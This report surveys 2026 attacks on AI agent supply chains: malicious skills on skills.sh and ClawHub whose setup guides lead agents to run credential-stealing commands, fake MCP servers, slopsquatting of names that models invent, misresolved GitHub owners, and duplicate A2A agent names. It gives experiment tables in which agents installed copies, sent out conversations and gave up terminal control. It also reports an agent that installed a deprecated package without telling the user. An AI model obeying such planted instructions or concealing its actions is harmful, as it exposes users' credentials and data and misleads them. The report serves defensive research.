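In these tests the assistants found and recommended the false component, but a person would still have had to download and run it. Island gives no success rate, and each request was for something free, which may have steered the assistants away from official products. The tests show that an assistant can lead its user to a false component without seeing a misspelt name.

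Registries could make such mistakes more likely. Island found more than 600 listings for the malicious skills and servers on public catalogues, some of which had copied the attackers' installation instructions. It could not tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the catalogues had collected them automatically.

Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but this figure has little to do with agents. It covers about 200 projects, including a supposed image generator and a tool for reading CVs. Island did not publish a separate total for the 800 fake skills and servers.

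### Official-looking publishers without malicious code

In June 2026, 23 plugins were discovered on ClawHub under official-looking scopes, the name prefixes meant to show who published a component. Nobody found malicious code in them, but they could still mislead users about who had made them, so they count as misleading names rather than malware.

Clean code also doesn't reveal the publisher's intentions. A publisher may attach a famous name to an honest plugin to attract users, or may publish a clean plugin, wait for it to become popular, and then change it, as the developer of postmark-mcp did. A campaign that began the following month used the second method.

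### The Paperclip and Browser Use campaign

In July 2026, someone using the name Karli published imitations of Paperclip, a tool for coordinating AI agents, and Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from public records and from tests in which the researchers ran the malware. Zenity Labs is the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents.

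Karli distributed the imitations as skills through skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel, and as packages through PyPI. The two routes had very different results:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | Karli registers a lookalike web address, sets up a lookalike GitHub organisation and copies the whole Paperclip project |
| 5 July | The copied skills first appear on skills.sh, still clean |
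| 6 July | Karli adds malicious code to the copied Paperclip program but leaves the skills clean |
| 11 July | Karli adds malicious setup instructions to the skills, which are trending on skills.sh |
| 13 July | A fake Browser Use package appears on PyPI, and defenders report it in under two hours |
| 20 July | A fake Paperclip package appears on PyPI, and defenders report it within an hour |
| 26 July | PyPI records the last downloads of both packages |
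| 30 July | Karli adds another way to start the malware, during installation of the copied program |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and projects |

Karli kept the contents of the copied skills but changed the publisher, adding "get" to the front of the genuine GitHub organisation's name. As with "github-mcp", the result does not look like a typing mistake. The web address was a more ordinary typosquat, with one extra letter.

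For six days the skills were exact copies of the genuine ones, so a scanner would have found nothing wrong with them, and they could collect installations and climb the registry's rankings. When Karli changed them on 11 July, the leading skill was eighth on the 24-hour trending list.

#### How the skills led agents to the malware

Skill authors often divide their instructions among several files so that an agent loads only what it needs. Karli used this structure to hide malicious instructions. The main file of each skill described legitimate work, such as planning or managing agents. The malicious instructions were in a separate setup guide, which the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

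The instructions in some skills sent the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which then referred it to the guide. A person or scanner that examined one of these skills by itself would have found no malicious command.

The guide could lead an agent to infect the computer in two ways. It presented a command to download and run a program from Karli's server as a normal part of setup. It also told the agent to install Karli's altered copy of Paperclip, which it called the only supported version, and warned against using the genuine package. Another document told agents to treat skills.sh as the authority on skills and not to look for a skill's GitHub address. An agent that followed this advice would have been less likely to notice the false publisher.

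The downloaded program searched for credentials in 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer and 108 on Windows. These included cloud accounts, databases, code-publishing accounts and the settings of AI coding tools. It packed up what it found, sent it to Karli's server and then deleted itself.

This is the clearest case of an agent's own decision starting the malware. The agent judged the setup guide relevant, opened it and ran the command. A person may have installed the skill, since the installation figures do not separate people from agents. Karli used a fake setup step to persuade agents, as attackers in the ClawHub campaign had done with people.

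#### Why defenders caught the packages first

The PyPI packages contained the credential-stealing program itself. Researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported both packages, and Amazon's scanning service also reported the first. For the second, Karli had posted harmless source code on GitHub but published a different, malicious file to PyPI, so reading the GitHub code would not have revealed the theft.

The skills contained only text that led to a program on Karli's server, and that text was in a file an agent might never open. No package registry could scan the program, because it didn't pass through one. The fake Browser Use skill was easier to detect because it directed agents to install the malicious PyPI package. When defenders reported that package, they also identified the part of the attack that did the damage.

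PyPI also had people and programs checking new packages for malware. The comparison is not quite a fair basis for concluding that skills.sh did not, because Karli's packages were malicious when they arrived, whereas the skills changed after they were listed, and because there were only two packages. Defenders caught the packages within two hours and reported them quickly, but PyPI recorded downloads until 26 July.

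#### What 1.7 million installs means

By early August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. Zenity stresses that the registry counts installations, not users. The total also combines several skills that shared a project and referred to one another.

The counts for individual skills suggest how much this inflated the total. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs, and the six skills averaged about 7,770, for a total of 46,600. Their counts must have been almost equal, as they would be if most installations included the whole set. Several skills later had almost 300,000 installs each, and six times that is close to the final total of 1.7 million. That total may therefore represent fewer than 300,000 installations of the set, and an automated system could have made many of them.

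Some of the early popularity is also hard to explain. One skill had 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after Karli copied the project, which is a lot for an unknown publisher's copy. Zenity does not accuse Karli of faking installs.

An installation could expose credentials only if the agent opened the setup guide and followed it, or if the user ran Karli's version of Paperclip. Help Net Security notes that installed skills usually stay unchanged until someone updates them. People who installed a clean copy before 11 July may therefore never have received the malicious guide, though their installations would still have made the skills look more popular to later users.

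Zenity does not know how many victims there were. It advises treating a computer as compromised if the malware ran, and investigating further if someone only installed a skill. Vercel and GitHub removed the material within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies of the instructions may remain on users' computers and in other catalogues.

### Servers that attacked at launch

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported an operation it called MIOU. Two of the operation's GitHub projects were MCP servers that used the names of the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Traders on these exchanges earn points that may entitle them to free tokens, and the servers offered to check a user's points and eligibility.

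A person had to find one of these servers, copy it from GitHub and connect an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to it. The malware then started as soon as the host launched the server. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server fetched its malicious program about 18 seconds after launch, before the agent called any tool, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026).

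The user could have avoided the attack only by not connecting the server. A safer model would have made no difference, because the attack did not depend on deceiving the model. Asking the user to approve each tool call would not have helped either, because the malware did not wait for approval.

The malware stole browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. It also watched for cryptocurrency addresses that the user copied and replaced them with the attackers' addresses. If the clerk in the invoice example paid a supplier in cryptocurrency by copying the supplier's address, the payment could go to the attackers even though the payments agent was genuine.

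The attackers made their projects look popular. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects and found that 1,222 (93%) looked like part of a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code. A MIOU project came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might plausibly try. People often judge an unfamiliar project by its stars and recent activity, but both were misleading here.

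Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments to 23 of the attackers' addresses, starting in February. This total excludes transfers between the attackers' own wallets and measures money received, not victims' losses. Apiiro did not give the number of victims. The total covers the whole operation. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that MIOU had 36 active projects, including trading bots and wallet tools, so the two MCP servers may have contributed very little of the money.

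GitHub had removed 17 of the projects by 26 November, when Apiiro published its report, but the attackers were still adding more two days later. The attackers did not use npm or PyPI, so scanners on those registries could not examine the code.

### How common are lookalike servers?

UpGuard (2026), a company that monitors its customers' security risks, searched for lookalikes without first looking for malware. In April 2026, it examined 18,000 public Claude Code settings files on GitHub and found many small variations in the names of MCP servers. Most were differences in capitalization, but some looked like typing mistakes.

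These variations are some evidence that users make the errors typosquatters need, but not the proof UpGuard takes them to be. The name in a settings file is usually just a label, so someone can misspell it and still connect to the right server. To measure actual mistakes, UpGuard would have had to compare the commands and web addresses that determine which server the host uses.

If a registry treats "HubSpot" and "hubspot" as different names, a stranger can register the second. But if software ignores capitalization, it may treat two servers from different publishers as the same one.

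UpGuard also searched four registries for 43 brand names taken from verified servers. For each official server, it found between 3 and 15 unverified ones using the same brand. These lookalikes made up 10% to 16% of all servers in the registries it studied.

The registries themselves varied greatly:

| Registry | Servers listed | How users could recognise an official server |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP Registry | 57 | It listed only official servers |
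| Official MCP Registry | about 1,000 | It had no "verified" label, though a name's prefix could hint at the publisher |
| Smithery | more than 3,500 | An "official" badge, on 8% of a sample of 847 |
| MCP.so | more than 17,000 | Some "official" labels, with unclear criteria |

UpGuard's survey measures how hard it is to pick out a company's own MCP server, a difficulty that an impostor would exploit. UpGuard did not test the servers for malware, so the survey does not show that 10% to 16% of MCP servers are malicious. As with the near-duplicates on npm, many of these servers may be honest connectors.

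People use unofficial servers. UpGuard found nine remote servers for HubSpot, a sales and marketing service. HubSpot ran only one of them, but all nine were receiving requests. On Smithery, the most-used server for GitHub ran code from an individual's GitHub account rather than GitHub's own. That individual may be honest, but anyone who took over the account might have been able to reach thousands of users.

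### Malicious from the first version?

In a survey published in November 2026, OX Security looked directly for malicious behaviour in open-source components. It found that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", according to Infosecurity Magazine. This seems to conflict with postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills, which both began clean.

The 82% is most likely a share of the MCP servers that OX had flagged, because it directly follows figures for MCP servers in Infosecurity Magazine's account. The article does not state this, and the figure might instead cover flagged components of every kind. It cannot be a share of all the components surveyed, or even of all the MCP servers, because then most of them would be malware. Without a clearer definition, the figure should not be applied to skills.

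The true share of components that began clean could be higher than the remaining 18%, because OX's data began in July 2026. If a server turned malicious in June, OX would have first observed it after the change and counted it as malicious from the start. Someone who first looked at postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 would have made the same mistake.

The history is even harder to check for servers that run on their publisher's own computers. OX found that 67% of servers ran this way, so outsiders could not verify which code was in use. OX could identify the source code's owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

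Even so, the 82% figure is consistent with the known incidents. Reports on ClawHavoc, FakeGit and MIOU mention no period when the fakes were harmless, and Karli's two PyPI packages were malicious when first published. An attacker who publishes hundreds of near-identical fakes has little reason to maintain a harmless version of each for weeks.

But a count of components gives each of those fakes the same weight as a false tool that many people use. The busiest account in the ClawHub campaign got almost 7,000 downloads across 354 skills, while the leading Paperclip skill alone had 7,800 installs on the day Karli changed it. The two sites may count differently, and neither figure is a number of people, but the Paperclip skills still spread widely despite being clean at first. Scanning new components at installation could catch many of the fakes in OX's figure, but it would have passed the clean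 versions of both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills.

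## Names that models invent and attackers register, 2026

Suppose the clerk in the invoice example asks the firm's assistant to find and install a skill for matching invoices to purchase orders, and the model suggests a hallucinated name. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails, causing little harm. If an attacker has registered it, the assistant installs the attacker's skill.

According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack slopsquatting in April 2025, combining "AI slop" and "typosquatting". Its success depends on how often models invent names and how often they repeat them.

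### Packages that did not exist

Researchers first measured the problem in code, where they call it package hallucination. In a study released in 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. On average, 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, as *PackMonitor* (2026) reports, and the models invented 205,474 names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated a prompt ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% appeared only once.

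Root.cz also describes an early test of whether anyone would install such a package. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security put an empty package on PyPI under the name "huggingface-cli", which models kept giving instead of the real "huggingface_hub". It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, some of them probably automatic. Alibaba also mistook the name for a real one and copied the wrong installation command into the documentation of one of its projects.

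Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen's prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Invented names made up 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among the strongest models.

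It is less clear that commercial models had improved. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted some correct code as wrong, mostly because a Python package and the module inside it can have different names. Fixing this and similar errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Before the fix, the rates ranged from roughly 4.6% to 6.1%, with the commercial average for 2024 falling within that range. Spracklen's figures probably contain some of the same errors.

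Checking that a package exists before installing it, as programmers are often told to do, does not rule out a wrong or malicious package. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One of them, "tabula", formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, but a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs "tabula-py". An invented name also passes the check once an attacker has registered it. The definition in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) allows for this by also counting a package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's training data ended.

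### Skills that did not exist

*Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of the same error with skills. The researchers used 15,000 prompts. For 10,000 of them, they took the description of a popular skill on SkillsMP, a catalogue of more than 1.7 million skills, and asked for the skill's name, so a correct answer always existed. The other 5,000 were questions people had posted on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News.

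Each prompt went to four models on their own and to eight combinations of a model with an agent program such as Claude Code or OpenClaw. The prompts told the models not to name a skill if they were unsure. Eleven of the 12 configurations could search the web. The twelfth, Claude Opus 4.7, had no web search because its training data already covered the skills standard.

The researchers put every recommended name into a standard spelling and checked it in two stages. They first looked for it in an index built from SkillsMP, ClawHub and several smaller collections. If it was missing, they searched GitHub for a skill file with that name. They counted a name as hallucinated only if both searches failed, and calculated

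hallucination rate = distinct invented names / distinct names recommended

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended 6,039 different names, of which 2,982 (49.4%) were invented. Each name counts once, no matter how many users the model gave it to.

| Configuration | Distinct names | Invented | Rate | Prompts with no skill named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
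| Claude Opus 4.7 (no search) | 2,051 | 753 | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5,771 | 2,965 | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini | 1,231 | 287 | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenCode, Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 4,389 | 1,208 | 27.5% | 69.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3,770 | 1,100 | 29.2% | 76.2% |
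| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5 9B | 4,551 | 1,719 | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| OpenCode, Granite 3.3 8B | 4,874 | 2,693 | 55.3% | 69.0% |
| OpenCode, Ministral-3 8B | 4,830 | 2,994 | 62.0% | 81.8% |

The rate is the share of names given that were invented, which can differ from a user's risk of seeing one. About a third of the few names Claude Code gave were invented, but it named no skill for 90.9% of the prompts, so its users could have seen an invented name in at most 9.1% of requests. The same model outside Claude Code named skills far more often and invented 2,982 names.

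The denominators of these percentages also include debris such as web addresses and broken text. Yuan and colleagues say they removed it before dividing, but their figures can be reproduced only if it is left in. Removing it would barely change the rate for most configurations, though it would raise the rate from 62.0% to 70.1% for Ministral, which produced the most debris.

The average rate was 43.1% on the forum questions and 29.4% on the skill descriptions. Yuan and colleagues consider the higher figure closest to real use, but it may well overstate how often a person looking for a skill gets a false one. They found the forum questions by searching for phrases such as "what tool can I use" and "best plugin", and then asked the models to answer with skills. Many of the people asking probably wanted ordinary software, and for many questions no suitable skill existed.

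Models still invented skill names when they searched the web. They tended to use the name of an ability or of a well-known product, such as Visual Studio Code. A search for either returns many results, which a model can mistake for evidence that a skill with that name exists.

Changing the models' settings also did little. At a different temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, models mostly produced a different wrong name. Some larger models did better. In a test on 4,000 prompts, Ministral's rate was 51% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 30% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

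### Could an attacker guess the names?

To find out how often models repeat the same false name, the researchers ran 500 of the prompts ten times on each of seven configurations. For each prompt that produced a false name, they counted how often the most frequent one appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name 7.8 times out of ten on average, and all ten times in 53% of cases. The open models were much less consistent, at 1.5 to 2 times out of ten.

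They then calculated what share of the false recommendations, counting repeats, an attacker could catch by registering the most frequent names. Across the seven configurations, the top 500 names covered 57%. For Sonnet alone, the top 25 covered 63% and the top 50 covered 96%.

An attacker would probably cover less than 57%, because Yuan and colleagues measured coverage on the same 500 prompts that had supplied the names, whereas an attacker would have to guess what strangers would ask. The 57% is also a share of the models' mistakes, and the same names would make up a much smaller share of everything the models recommended.

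The evidence that different models invent the same names is weaker. Out of 5,669 distinct false names, 410 came from more than one configuration. The researchers say that models recommended these shared names unusually often, because they make up 7.2% of the names but 15.3% of the "events". The arithmetic only fits if each unshared name counts as one event, however often a model gave it, so the comparison doesn't show how often models recommended the names. The totals also conflict with the earlier table, where the counts of invented names add up to 18,338. With only 410 shared, 5,669 names could produce at most 10,179. The 5,669 may be a subset that passed some further check.

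Churilov's figures for packages are firmer. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

Yuan and colleagues also tested once whether an agent would install a skill published under an invented name. They chose a name that Claude Code repeatedly invented for one prompt and published a harmless skill under it on GitHub. In an isolated environment, Claude Code recommended the name again. When they told it to install its recommendation, it searched GitHub, found their skill and installed it.

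### Why misspelling filters miss them

Most invented names differ too much from any real name for a filter based on edit distance to catch them. Yuan and colleagues compared their 5,669 invented names with the names of 22,805 real skills and found that the median invented name was six edits from the nearest real one. Only 9.3% were close enough to look like misspellings. If a real skill is called "invoice-matching" and the model calls it "purchase-order-checker", the two names mean nearly the same thing but have few letters in the same places.

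The distances depend on the size of the catalogue, though. SkillsMP has more than 70 times as many skills as the researchers used for this comparison, so checking against all of them would put more of the invented names close to a real one. Package registries show this effect. Of Churilov's 104 shared names, 54 were one edit away from a registered package and 81 were within two. Churilov considers the second figure nearly meaningless, because npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000, so almost any short name has a neighbour. A filter that used a full catalogue would therefore catch more invented names, but it would also block a great many honest publishers.

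Asking a model to check the names was no better. The researchers showed seven models a mixture of real and invented skill names and asked whether each existed, and the models rejected nearly all of them. When judging names from their own earlier answers, the models rejected about 91% of the invented ones but recognised only 10% of the real ones. The average of the two rates was 51%, about the same as random guessing.

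### Giving the model a list of real names

The most successful defence had the model choose from a list of real skills instead of relying on its memory. For each request, a retrieval program picked the ten real skills whose names and descriptions were closest in meaning to the request, and the researchers told the model to recommend only from those ten. They tested this on four open models with 2,000 prompts. Each table cell gives the figure without the list, then with it.

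| Model | Invented names | Prompts with no skill named | Correct skill named, where one existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% → 1.6% | 81.9% → 74.2% | 1.7% → 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% → 10.0% | 70.2% → 63.0% | 2.2% → 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% → 0.9% | 77.0% → 76.2% | 16.5% → 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% → 0.6% | 66.5% → 58.4% | 20.7% → 16.0% |

With the list, the average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but no model named the right skill more than 16.0% of the time. The two models that had been best at naming the right skill got worse.

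In tests by Yuan and colleagues, all four models answered more often with the list than without it. This is evidence against their conclusion that the defence improves safety mainly by making models decline to answer. Instead, the models seem to have replaced invented names with real ones, often for the wrong skill. This prevents attacks that rely on invented names, but a real skill can also be malicious, as the hundreds of fakes on ClawHub were.

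The other defences had larger drawbacks. When the researchers asked each model to review its answer and remove any name it could not verify, the average rate fell only to 33.2%, while the share of prompts for which the models named no skill rose from 73.9% to 87.4%. Accepting a name only if two models produced it independently removed 92.8% of the invented names, but also 55.2% of the real ones.

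Retrieval helps with code packages as well. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), it lowered the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. It did best of the seven methods compared, three of which made the problem worse. *PackMonitor* describes a stricter approach that checks package names while the model is writing them.

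All these methods need a trustworthy list. If a program copies its list from an open registry every night, a skill that an attacker registers will be on the list by the next day. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend using an authenticated index and having registries reserve the names that models often invent.

### Real skills under names the assistant got wrong

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the user asks for a component that does exist, but the assistant gets its name wrong when requesting it from the registry. A skill on ClawHub has a display name, which people see, and a unique registered name, which the installation program needs. The assistant has to work out the registered name from the display name, and the researchers found two ways it fails.

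First, the assistant may drop a word from a skill's name. For example, someone who asks for a skill registered as "skill-planner" may get whatever is registered as "planner". The researchers think this happens because ClawHub's installation instructions, which the assistant reads first, repeat the word "skill" so often that the model treats it as filler. They tested this with ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, which had 212,000 installs. In 40 trials on four models, the assistant never chose the right name, and in 38 it chose the same unregistered one.

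Second, the display name may be quite unlike the registered name, so a person who copies the display name from ClawHub's own page may give the assistant an unregistered name. Searching the marketplace may not help the assistant find the skill. For three skills with Chinese documentation, an English request did not return the real skill in the first ten results.

Spira and colleagues tried to install each of 14 skills ten times, using OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistant chose an unregistered name in 127 of the 140 attempts and the right one in the other 13. The researchers had picked skills whose names looked likely to cause errors, so the 91% failure rate does not apply to ClawHub as a whole. On ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two other assistants that use ClawHub, three of the skills failed just as reliably.

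### Projects on GitHub

The same team tested requests to download software from GitHub, where an address includes the owner's account and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project, so the model has to supply the owner. The researchers asked six models for the command to download each of ten projects from 2025 and five much older ones, 100 times each. The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of answers for the recent projects and 0.9% for the older ones, which had existed long enough to appear in the training data.

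The paper's abstract gives the highest rate for GitHub projects as 85%, while its introduction gives 100%. The detailed results support 100%, which was the rate in 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project. Neither figure measures the share of requests that an attacker could capture, because many of the wrong answers named an existing account or an obvious placeholder such as "username". In 27% of answers for recent projects, the model named an unclaimed account that an attacker could have registered.

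In 1,381 usable runs, Cursor's command-line agent gave the correct owner 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first and 0.9% of the time when it did not. Web search failed in Yuan's study because it could confirm only that a phrase meant something, whereas a search for a GitHub project usually finds the project's own page, with the owner in the address.

Whether an agent searched depended on the model and on trivial differences in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" one of the projects but searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it. Gemini 3 Flash did roughly the reverse.

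### From a wrong name to a successful attack

Spira and colleagues then registered some of the wrong names themselves and put harmless copies of the real components under them. They counted how often each product fetched the copy. Afterwards, they added hidden instructions to the files on their own computers and tested whether the agent would follow them. They asked each coding product for the same GitHub project in 20 trials.

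| Product and model | Fetched the copy | Type of attack | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | Runs a program | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | Misuses the agent's tools | 4 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | Runs a program | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | Runs a program | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI 0.25.0, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | Misuses the agent's tools | 7 of 20 |
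| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | Runs a program | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | Runs a program | 7 of 20 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | Runs a program | 9 of 20 |

Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the altered files only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read them without being asked.

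The personal assistants did worse. The researchers tested them in ten trials of each stage, and the second stage began with the altered skill already installed.

| Assistant and model | Installed the copy | Sent out the conversation | Gave control of the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
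| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ZeroClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NanoClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused.

The experiments were small and ran on the researchers' own machines, and the researchers did not build the botnet named in the paper's title. The malicious versions never went through GitHub's or ClawHub's malware checks, which might have caught some of them. ClawHub made this point in its reply, but it agreed that wrongly resolved names were a supply-chain risk and said it was considering stronger checks on near-matching names.

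Most of the other companies did not accept that the problem was theirs. GitHub replied that letting people create projects under available names was expected behaviour and the fault lay with the agents. OpenClaw said its security policy already treats an installed skill as trusted. Anthropic excluded model hallucinations from its bug bounty programme and referred the researchers to another address. NanoClaw pointed out that the attacker would still be confined to the agent's isolated container, which protects the user's computer but not the data inside the container. Google filed a bug for its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings.

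### Outdated servers from memory

A model can also suggest a name that was once a good choice but is now outdated. In November 2026, Glow Labs, the research team of a security company, reported on real coding sessions in which agents had picked MCP servers that their makers no longer maintained. In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub connector. GitHub has its own MCP server, but the agent chose an old one from a project that Anthropic had archived in May 2025.

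Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of the sessions the agent appeared to have supplied the old name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for it. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an outdated server, so these figures don't measure how often agents make this mistake.

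These servers have real names and a real publisher, so they are not fake components. However, they contain four serious flaws that the maintainers do not plan to fix. One lets an attacker use a prompt injection to run any command on the user's computer. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. The outdated packages had more than 17.3 million npm downloads after July 2025, including downloads by people and automated systems as well as agents.

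Searching for a package before installing it helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. In one session, the agent looked the package up on npm, received a message that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

### Newer models

The makers of the main commercial models in these experiments have since released newer ones. Spira's GitHub tests mostly used models from 2025, and the latest Claude model in Yuan's study was Opus 4.7. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either study using the leading models of late 2026. Help Net Security's account of the Glow Labs research names the companies behind the models but not the versions.

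More recent training data alone may not solve the problem. Opus 4.7 had learned about skills in training yet still invented 36.7% of its names, and new projects will always appear after a model's training ends. Changes to the surrounding product may matter more. Spira and colleagues compared the January and April 2026 versions of Cursor's command-line agent, using the same model and project. The older version gave a wrong owner in 65% to 75% of runs. When the user told the newer version to clone the project, it was wrong in only 5.6% of runs because it nearly always searched first. When the user asked it to print the command instead, it was wrong in 90%.

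### Have criminals used this?

The best-known candidate for such an attack is PhantomRaven, a campaign on npm that Koi described in October 2025. The attackers had published 126 packages that stole programmers' credentials and had more than 86,000 installs, according to The Hacker News (2025). Endor Labs later found another 88 packages from the same campaign, 81 of which were still available when it reported them.

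Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that Koi linked the PhantomRaven package names to slopsquatting. PhantomRaven is therefore probably a case of criminals using names that models invented, but the install figures do not show how many victims were following a model's suggestion. Some could instead have misremembered the name of a real package.

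Churilov checked 2,282 package names that models had invented and found that 25 had been registered about six months later. One of those packages had contained malware before npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep them out of attackers' hands. Part of the list had been public by accident for those six months. The published names were no more likely to be registered than the rest, but with only 104 of them, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

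At least 23 package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before Churilov's tests. Models can therefore keep recommending a name after a registry has removed the malware behind it. The overlap does not prove that attackers had predicted the models' errors, since the models may have learned the names from the malicious packages or from articles about them.

Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, gives a secondhand account of an engineer at the software firm Softjourn who almost installed malware under a name that a coding agent had invented. The firm required people to check such packages by hand, and the engineer noticed that the project was a few days old and had hardly any downloads.

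Invented names can spread without any attacker. In October 2025, someone published 47 skills that a model had written, and one of them told agents to install an npm package called "react-codeshift", a blend of two real names. Other people copied the skills, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 GitHub projects, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering the package before an attacker could. It then received a couple of downloads a day. Eriksen's employer, the security company Aikido, attributes these to agents following the skills, though automatic mirrors could also explain so few downloads. Any agent that did follow the skills' instructions would have run whatever code the name's owner had published.

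There is even less evidence of criminal use for skills. Neither Yuan nor Spira reports an attacker registering a skill name because models had invented it, and the known fakes on ClawHub and skills.sh imitated tools or subjects that people were already looking for.

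## Duplicate agent names and misdirected tasks, September 2026

An orchestrator can ask for exactly the right name and still reach the wrong agent. A2A agents name themselves, so two agents in the same chain can both go by "payments". The independent security researcher Adithyan Arun Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, examined seven open-source programs that mishandle this situation. In tests, six of them sent the task to the wrong agent, a fault that Kumar calls wrong-peer dispatch. (A different Kumar led the 2018 study of Alexa.)

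This can happen even when the language model correctly chooses "payments", because ordinary program code then delivers the task to a stranger's agent with the same name. A more capable model would therefore not prevent it. In the 2025 experiments on similar tools, by contrast, the attacker's description influenced the model's choice.

### How the task goes astray

In the invoice example, the fault would work like this:

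1. The manufacturer's programmers give the host the web address of the payments company's agent. The host fetches the Agent Card from that address, finds the name "payments" on it, and files the connection under that name.
2. Later the firm adds an exchange-rate agent from another company. The name on its card is also "payments", either from the start or after an update.
3. The host accepts the second card without objecting to the duplicate.
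4. The clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The orchestrator decides, correctly, that this is a job for "payments".
5. The host looks up "payments", finds the connection to the exchange-rate agent, and sends it the supplier's name, the amount and the account number.

The exchange-rate agent can then falsely report the invoice as paid.

In the first two steps, the host could tell the agents apart by the addresses their cards came from. But it then stored the connections under a label that each agent's owner controls, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the payments company, forge its login or copy its web address.

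Which agent gets the task depends on how the host looks up names. Under a first-match rule, the host keeps both agents and picks the first, as Cursor did with same-named tools. Under a last-replaces rule, the host keeps only one connection per name, so the newer card overwrites the older one. An attacker who registers after the legitimate agent would normally get the task only under the last-replaces rule.

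The third arrangement uses a message broker, a program that passes messages between other programs. Each agent collects its tasks from a queue named after it, so two agents with the same name share a queue. The broker's settings determine whether the newcomer receives the tasks, waits as a backup, or stops the real agent from receiving them.

### What the attacker needs first

Kumar lists five conditions, all of which must hold for an attack on the privacy or accuracy of a task:

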